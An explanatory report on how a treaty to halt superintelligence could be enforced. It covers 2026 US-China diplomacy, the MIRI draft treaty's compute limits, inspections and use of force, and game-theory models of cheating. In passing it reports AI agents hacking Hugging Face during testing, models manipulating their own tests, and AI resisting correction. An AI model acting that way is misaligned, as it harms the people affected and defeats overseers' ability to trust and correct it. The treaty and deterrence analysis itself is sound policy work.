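# Incentives and enforcement in an international treaty to halt superintelligence

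## What a halt on superintelligence would ask of states and companies

Under a treaty to halt superintelligence, states would agree to stop work that leads to artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at every, or nearly every, cognitive task. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, though campaigners and researchers have written drafts. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, but for other reasons. Getting governments and companies to comply with a ban would be harder than writing one, because they expect more capable AI to bring them money and military strength. A treaty would have to make joining and complying worth more to them than staying out or cheating.

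Nobody has yet built superintelligence, although existing systems outdo people at many separate tasks. Supporters of a halt argue that AI companies have no reliable way to make a system pursue the aims its makers intend, and that a system far more capable than its makers could resist correction, so a single failure might be irreversible. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. That figure is one person's judgement. US President Donald Trump has called the fear a "hoax", as Reuters reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country needs no moratorium and would lose the race to China if it regulated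 too heavily. A government that holds such views might still join a halt if the rewards for joining were large enough or the consequences of staying out were serious enough.

### What a halt would forbid

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs its tasks better. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A halt would forbid training runs above some limit, which draft treaties express in training compute. The measure is imperfect, but more compute has generally meant a more capable model, and very large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can find.

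A limit on compute alone would weaken with time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a training run within the limit may produce a model that would have required a forbidden run a year earlier. A halt would therefore also have to cover some research. The most likely target is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, because it could speed up every other line of research at once.

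A halt would require owners to register their AI chips and sellers to report where the chips go. A training run is hard to hide if every large stock of chips has a known location and owner, but a few warehouses of untracked chips would undo that. Existing AI would stay in use, which complicates inspection. A data centre that runs a permitted model for customers can use the same chips to train a forbidden one, so inspectors can't tell which it is doing just by seeing that the chips are running.

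### Whose conduct matters

A halt would depend first on the United States and China, because most of the leading developers work in one or the other and either country could make it fail on its own. Each would have to stop its own companies and accept some form of inspection that satisfies the other. Trump has said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

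Other states have chips or the means to make them. Factories in Taiwan produce most of the world's most advanced chips, a single Dutch company supplies the machines that print their finest circuits, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. Under a halt, these governments would need to turn away customers and open sales records, at a real loss to some of their largest companies. States that host data centres matter too. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting gives those customers the use of chips that never enter China.

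A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that did not join would have no obligations under it. Even a small non-party with cheap electricity could host developers who wanted to leave a country under the halt, much as some islands host companies that want to avoid tax. The parties could pay it to join or refuse to sell it chips, but they could not treat its data centres as a breach of the treaty.

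A treaty would be signed by states, but companies and their researchers do the work it would halt, so each government would have to write its obligations into domestic law and punish those who broke it. Events in September 2026 illustrate some of the pressures on companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's work. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks. Yet Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion, with a warning in its prospectus that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Voluntary restraint lasts while competitors also hold back, or while owners tolerate the cost. Researchers pose a separate difficulty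 because they would still know how to train models after a state sealed their data centres.

### The terms of enforcement

Participation means whether a state joins a treaty and stays in it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. Compliance means whether a state or company bound by a treaty does what it requires. Iraq belonged to the same treaty in the 1980s while it worked secretly towards a bomb. Measures that improve one can weaken the other. If a treaty punishes its members harshly for breaches and leaves outsiders alone, a government considering cheating has a good reason to stay out.

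An inducement is a benefit offered in return for joining or complying, like the lower premium an insurer gives a driver who installs a speed recorder. A sanction is a penalty imposed on a state, company or person for an act, usually by limiting trade, finance or travel. In 2012, for instance, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil because of Iran's nuclear programme. Both work mainly through what the target expects to happen. A threat or promise is credible when its target expects the other side to carry it out. Parents who threaten to cancel a holiday they have paid for and badly want themselves are seldom credible, and governments have the same trouble whenever a sanction would hurt their own exporters. A promised reward is also worth less if the next president can withdraw it.

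Rewarding compliance or punishing a breach requires verification, which means gathering evidence about whether parties are complying. For example, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory to see what came out.

Evidence also has to arrive in time to stop a violation. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete a forbidden project. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Response time is how long others need to detect a violation, agree on it and stop it. A treaty can stop a forbidden project before it is complete only if the response time is shorter than the breakout time.

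Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months. Inspectors notice unusual power use after six weeks and spend another month confirming it. Governments then have about six weeks to agree on what happened and act, and economic sanctions rarely work that fast. This margin would shrink each year if chips and training methods kept improving while inspection procedures stayed the same. Late enforcement is also more harmful here than in most fields. A country that breaks a trade agreement can later pay for the damage. But the makers of a finished model can copy it, and if the advocates of a halt are right about the danger, no later penalty would make up for the harm. The threat of punishment can still deter violators if they believe it and expect to be around to face it.

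### Where politics stood in December 2026

Calls for restraint on AI reached the United Nations in the week of 21 September 2026, at the opening of the General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week and gives the response of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address on Tuesday, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face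 briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

None of this amounts to a halt. A government can endorse human control and keep racing, and pacing only slows work towards the same end. Aguirre went further and called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and exclusion from national markets for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. However, he proposed these penalties as national laws for each country to adopt separately.

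Trump hosted Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington that same week. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. He also wrote that China's position was the same. The two governments still agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though the Associated Press saw "no major breakthroughs" in the visit as a whole (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

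The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" covers the "risks and benefits" of AI as a whole. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explained that the White House uses this name because the two sides agreed to adopt Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Some compare the channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would warrant its use or what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could shorten the response time in an emergency by helping the two governments establish what has happened sooner, but it would not oblige either of them to act.

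Within days Trump had ruled out going further. He said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the middle of the month, also reported by KSL, 55% of Americans surveyed said it would be good to slow AI development. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would support a treaty with inspectors and sanctions, which would go further than slowing development.

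The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described warm gestures and unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. What they agreed about AI depends on who is telling it:

- Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He spoke to NBC of minimum guardrails and added that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant, by the account of a financial news aggregator, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
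- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, claimed something more definite the next day: the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Reuters reported his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- On the Chinese side, Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to the state news agency's Russian-language report, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). This was a statement of what ought to happen.

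The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), an article on the small news site EconoTimes. For now, then, only the American side has vouched for Bessent's version. Even if Beijing confirmed it, a rule about who launches a military operation would still let both countries train any model they liked.

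Trump and Xi openly disagreed about global rules for AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he again pressed for cooperation on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) drew the same contrast. Xi named no limit that China would accept on its own developers, and keeping AI under human control is compatible with building much more of it, so China's position should not be read as support for a halt.

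No agreement between the United States and China on AI contains penalties. The reported commitments don't cap training compute or give inspectors a right of entry, so they contain no rule that either side could prove the other had broken. If one government hid a serious incident, the other could complain through the new channel or stop using it. The new limits on advanced chips, which Washington imposed on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, were meant to protect the US lead in AI, and China had broken no AI agreement. Russian President Vladimir Putin, who joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a separate declaration on peace and nuclear risk, acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with that declaration. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the business left to settle.

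## Penalties and rewards in the draft treaties

The fullest text on enforcing a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each, and sets out who would decide what after a breach. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that negotiators would need to revise, and they accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty with a worldwide cap on training compute in 2023, and Miotti's campaign group ControlAI called for twenty years without superintelligence in *A Narrow Path* (2024).

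### The limits

Under the MIRI draft, nobody in a member state may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, with a few exceptions for uses such as medicine. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times that much to train its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin in case better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

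A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data first. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, so either country could block a Brazilian university's mid-sized model, for example. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A second rule would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a registered building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters. The number 16 follows from the compute limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half of that, so 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.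 Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore do a little unapproved training, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

That two-year training time would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After a year of this, the same 16 chips could do in eight months what now takes them two years. Article VIII therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient or allow it to be spread across many small sites.

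The definitions make violations easier to prove. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would need to show how large the training run was, but not what the developer meant to do with it.

### Chips as the reward for joining

A state that joins can buy AI chips, because sales between members have a presumption of approval. Sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. Sellers would also need permission to supply non-parties with other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The industry introduced that technology around 2011, and ordinary cars and televisions contain chips made with it, so staying out could be expensive even for a country with no AI companies.

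Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to own and make chips, without other states acting against it, as a positive incentive to join. Most governments already have that freedom, so for them the offer amounts to a threat to take it away. China would gain something new, because the draft would normally allow the chip sales that Washington now restricts. This would be a real concession by the United States. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the consent of both governments, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave.

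Non-parties could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off this access too, along with access to AI models over the internet, if more pressure were needed. They also mention security benefits for states that join and economic sanctions for reluctant ones, but do not quantify either.

### Who decides after a suspected breach

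An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. Every proactive decision would need the consent of both countries, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs day-to-day inspections. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

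Governments would first enforce the treaty against their own companies and researchers. Article IX requires each member to set up an agency that penalises forbidden research in proportion to the offence and heavily enough to deter it. Each state would choose the amounts, and because the text sets no minimum, a government that wanted to shelter its companies could set fines too low to deter them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for fines and prison, and suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

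When one state suspects another, a faster procedure begins. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The accuser and the accused both have to accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 such visits a year. If the Council then finds a violation, it can do any of the following:

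- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions
- require the state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend what the draft terms "protective actions", which include force

If everyone cooperated, inspectors could enter a site within about a week of the first complaint, soon enough to interrupt a training run that takes months. But the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself, because the MIRI draft lets an accused power on the Council prevent the visit by withholding its consent. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention but did not adopt its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

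Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two powers check on each other independently. Each would gather its own intelligence, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. American officials who saw convincing signs of a secret Chinese project would not need the Council to tell them about it. But they would still lack a formal finding to show the other countries that would be asked to join any sanctions.

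### Force and withdrawal

Article XII allows any member to take protective actions where there is "credible evidence" that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include hacking a data centre to sabotage its work, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. They are a last resort, so a government should first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it may skip these steps when time is short. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. Scher and colleagues base the article's legality on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though lawyers disagree about whether that right covers pre-emptive attacks.

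American inspectors would need China's consent to enter a suspected Chinese data centre, but the American government could decide alone, without a vote, to bomb it. A government that was refused an inspection would have weaker evidence when deciding whether to attack.

The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that used force unnecessarily or disproportionately. If the consensus rule applies here too, the United States and China could each block a finding against their own strikes, but smaller members could not. Most treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues argue for writing it into the text because a plain warning deters better and a written rule lets the drafters add safeguards against misuse. The promise not to retaliate still looks weak, because a nuclear-armed country whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably not feel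 bound by it.

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. During the twelve months, the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. On paper, then, withdrawal would not free a government to develop superintelligence, which would be its most likely reason for leaving.

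A government set on building superintelligence would have little reason to surrender its chips, and it could lock inspectors out on the day it gave notice. The clause's main benefit would be to give the remaining members an early and unmistakable sign of that government's intent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They describe stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Their draft does not make either a condition of membership.

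### A council that votes by majority

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published a similar treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its training limits, clause on force and withdrawal rule are nearly the same as those in the MIRI text, but it treats the two leading powers differently. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the other parties elect, and none of the 15 would have a veto. Eight members could vote to send inspectors into an American data centre over American objections, and an ordinary majority could declare a violation.

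Such a council, deciding by majority, could rule against a great power, but the great powers may refuse to join it for that reason. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that control should reflect who leads in AI and that an agreement is easier to adjust when few governments have to consent. Their rule makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to join, but it removes much of the means of making them comply.

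The two drafts also differ in how they share information. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China receive everything that inspectors learn, and other members depend on what those two choose to pass on. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, an international agency keeps the details of declared training runs confidential unless it finds a breach, in which case it gives every party enough evidence to judge for itself. Governments that had seen the evidence themselves would find it easier to justify costly sanctions to their exporters.

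### Agreements that slow development

MIRI does not expect governments to move straight to a full halt, so it suggests a path in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits would follow. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit the second stage. Proposals from the same month suggest steps that might come between such a channel and a halt.

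Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering and blacklists countries with weak controls. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed that the two governments leave aside the general speed of development and agree in advance on when to brake. They would choose a set of warning signs, for example:

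- a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
- increasingly clever attempts by models to manipulate their own tests
- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual jump in the use of computing power

Specified kinds of work would slow or pause when the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it.

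Warning signs can track the danger more closely than a fixed number of operations, but they are easier to dispute. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's electricity use, but usually only the developer can tell whether its model has begun to manipulate its tests, and the developer has a reason not to disclose it. One of the signs may already have appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If the two governments had signed Wagman's pact in the spring, they might have disagreed that autumn about whether it required them to apply the brakes.

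Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

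None of these steps is a halt. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and said that it does not mean an end to training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more bluntly described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also proposed there laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is the main research a halt would forbid, so the two approaches overlap on it, even though Amodei rejects the wider ban.

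Until such laws exist, Amodei's plan depends on market pressure. He argued that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies soon take an interest in it, and that customers can have a similar influence. This may well work for measures that require little sacrifice. It seems less likely to hold back a company that expects to win the race by moving faster.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time. A slower pace agreed among companies could benefit whichever company was ahead.

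The same difficulty is worse between countries. Amodei presents preserving the American lead as an advantage of coordinated pacing, and he wants to keep export controls on China while negotiating with it. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat would push China into an agreement, whereas most penalties in the MIRI draft punish breaches of an existing one.

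AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how the United States could begin slowing AI development without China. The group's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now suggests that the reverse order may be better. One reason is that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by acting alone than it would if China's progress didn't depend on American models.

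The table compares the four proposals that describe a working arrangement.

| Proposal | What triggers a response | Who decides | Penalty | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training over the limits, unregistered chips or forbidden research | The United States and China together; any member alone for protective actions | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | Permission to buy and use AI chips |
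| If Anyone Builds It | Much the same | A majority of a 15-member council; any member alone for protective actions | Much the same | Much the same |
| Wagman | Agreed warning signs | The governments, which choose the signs in advance | A cost high enough to make cheating a bad bet | Confidence that the rival is also held back |
| Amodei | Safety work falling behind the abilities of models | Companies, with outside evaluators; governments later | Market pressure at first, then whatever the law provides | Time for safety work without loss of commercial position |

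### What negotiators would still have to settle

Neither MIRI text contains a schedule of payments, even for the chipmaking countries whose companies would lose customers. Scher and colleagues note that the American government would owe compensation if it seized private chips, and their draft reduces that cost by leaving large data centres in private hands. They propose no similar compensation for a foreign government that gives up a growing industry. The Council's members would fund the regular budget and decide how to divide it, so any payments to other states would need a separate agreement.

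The standard of proof is just as open, because neither text defines "credible evidence" and the state that wants to act is the first to judge whether it has any. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after both governments had called their evidence strong. A treaty could require a state to show its evidence to a technical panel before using force, though this would cause some delay and some exposure of its spies. Article II helps once someone has measured a training run, but a government deciding whether to strike may know only that a building uses a lot of electricity.

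The MIRI draft does not set the size of sanctions either, or how long they last. The Council can call for sanctions, but the draft does not oblige members to impose them. Neither a company planning to cheat nor the government protecting it could therefore work out what it stood to lose.

The largest gap is that, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each block formal penalties against themselves. Each would have to deter the other by threatening to act alone, through sanctions, sabotage or a return to the race. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders could have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

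## When keeping a treaty pays better than breaking it

The MIRI draft lists penalties without setting their size. Penalties must be heavy enough to deter cheating, but if they are too heavy, governments may not join. A short calculation shows where those limits lie. It assumes that governments weigh gains against losses, which they do only roughly, and it measures both in the same arbitrary units.

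### Two conditions

The calculation needs six quantities:

- R is the value of membership to a state that obeys, such as safety from a rival's project and access to chips.
- O is the value of staying out.
- G is the extra gain from cheating if nobody stops it.
- S is the penalty for cheating.
- p is the chance that other members catch a cheat and stop the project in time.
- f is the chance that they punish an honest member by mistake.

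An honest member gets R but runs a small risk of wrongful punishment, so it can expect R − fS. If a member cheats, there is a chance p that the others stop it, in which case it loses the benefits of membership and pays the penalty. Otherwise it keeps those benefits and gains G as well. On average, then, a cheat can expect (1 − p)(R + G) − pS. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when R − fS is no smaller than that, which rearranges to:

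pR + (p − f)S ≥ (1 − p)G

A state will join only if honest membership is at least as good as staying out:

R − fS ≥ O

A heavier penalty makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The first condition also depends on accurate inspections. If inspectors accused honest members as often as they caught cheats, p would equal f and no penalty would deter anyone.

Suppose R is 20, G is 100, f is 5% and O is 18. Successful cheating is then worth five times as much as membership, and staying out is nearly as good as joining. If p is 80%, the first condition becomes 16 + 0.75S ≥ 20, so the penalty must be at least about 5.3. The second becomes 20 − 0.05S ≥ 18, so any penalty from there up to 40 meets both conditions.

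If p falls to 50%, the penalty has to be at least 89. An honest member would then have a 5% chance of losing 89, which reduces the value of membership to about 15.6. Staying out is worth 18, so nobody joins.

| Chance of catching and stopping a cheat | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which states still join |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None needed | 40 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 40 |
| 70% | 24.6 | 40 |
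| 60% | 50.9 | 40 |
| 50% | 88.9 | 40 |

With these values, no penalty deters cheating when p is below about 64%. Above about 83%, the loss of membership is enough by itself. Better detection can therefore deter cheating where heavier penalties cannot, because it makes cheating less attractive without making honest membership riskier.

Members have other ways to save the treaty when p is 50%. If they cut wrongful punishment from 5% to 2%, penalties between about 83 and 100 would work. If they made staying out worth 15 instead of 18, for example by refusing to sell chips to non-parties, penalties between 89 and 100 would work. But both remedies require a penalty more than four times as large as the whole value of membership, and a government might doubt that the others would impose it.

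### Stopping a violation in time

p depends on both detecting cheating and stopping it in time. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing a secret training run, and governments then have a 60% chance of stopping it before it finishes, p is only 54%, which is too low for the treaty in the example to succeed. Cheating discovered after breakout counts as unpunished, because a government that controlled a superintelligence could probably ignore sanctions.

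AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Even if that is right, p could be low if governments spent months arguing about what to do. American officials faced the same issue with nuclear weapons. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) records that Congress required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements in 1977, and that the Carter administration took this to mean spotting significant evasion in time to respond effectively.

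The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. Absorption provides 81% of its progress at first, but there is less to absorb as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, during which the leader can respond.

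Both countries keep installing chips during Gan's pause. Their compute doubles every six months, and because returns diminish, their research capacity doubles every year. By month 24, a secret project could close the same gap in 5.74 months. As cheating gets faster, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it, until monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

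Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, so the trend is more believable than the dates. Gan's main example also holds the leader's ability to cheat fixed, and cooperation could end sooner without that assumption. The result is still hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which envisages a five-year pause. A treaty that limited the production of new chips would make cooperation last longer in Gan's model, where it ends because compute grows.

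Fast detection also lowers G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in checks on how their owners use them. If those checks reported violations almost immediately, a cheat would have little time to build a lead before its rivals resumed work too. It would need a decisive step that it could complete "perhaps in a matter of hours". The checks work only if the cheat cannot tamper with them.

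### What a government thinks it would win

Cheating on most treaties clearly brings some gain. A country that exceeds its fishing quota, for example, has more fish. With superintelligence, the gain from cheating, G, depends on whether a government expects to control what it builds.

Let q be the chance that superintelligence destroys everyone, including its makers. If victory is worth V and catastrophe costs C, then:

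G = (1 − q)V − qC

Suppose a government values victory at 200 and puts the cost of catastrophe at 800. If it thinks q is 10%, G is 100, as in the earlier example. At 20%, G is zero. At 30%, G is −100, and the government would obey the treaty without inspectors or penalties. But if it sees no danger, G is 200. With p at 80%, the penalty needed to deter it is then 32, six times the 5.3 needed when q was 10%. A leader who dismisses the danger as a hoax, as Trump has, is much harder to deter than one who takes it seriously. Beliefs can also change after a government signs. If its scientists told it that they had solved the safety problem, its G would rise even if they were wrong.

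The formula assumes that nobody else will build superintelligence. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a government cannot avoid the danger by obeying the treaty, and may as well try to build superintelligence first. Much of the research on AI races concerns the fear that a rival will not stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

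They think this misjudges the payoffs. A race would raise the risk of several catastrophes, including loss of control and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing, and the winner might not dominate the others. If these dangers make racing alone worth less than 3, neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider that certainty implausible.

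Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control has to seem before a halt is in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. There are four possible results:

- If both countries fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
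- If neither fears it enough, both race. This is most likely when they are close to level.
- At intermediate levels of fear, each would pause if it could be sure the other would.
- In some unequal contests, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it.

If two countries both want to pause but distrust each other, a treaty would mainly need to provide verification. If both prefer to race, it would have to change the payoffs through penalties and rewards. If one country is ahead, it would mostly have to restrain the one behind.

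Roussel and colleagues also find that a halt becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in AI may therefore make a halt harder by removing that doubt. They argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But their model depends on what governments believe, and governments may not share the public's caution. The model also leaves out inspection, so it can show when states would want a halt but not whether they could trust each other to keep it.

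### Repeated play and the final prize

Governments often cooperate without any outside authority because they expect to deal with each other again. A country that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation for years. Game theorists call these repeated dealings "repeated play". The harshest response to cheating is the "grim strategy", in which one violation ends cooperation permanently.

Suppose two countries face the same prisoner's dilemma every year and value each year's payoff at 95% of the previous year's. If both always cooperate, each gets 3 a year, for a discounted total of 60. If one cheats, it gets 4 in the first year but only 2 a year afterwards, because the other permanently stops cooperating. Its total falls to 42, so cheating leaves it worse off. With these payoffs, permanently ending cooperation with a cheater, known as the grim strategy, deters cheating as long as each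 country values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

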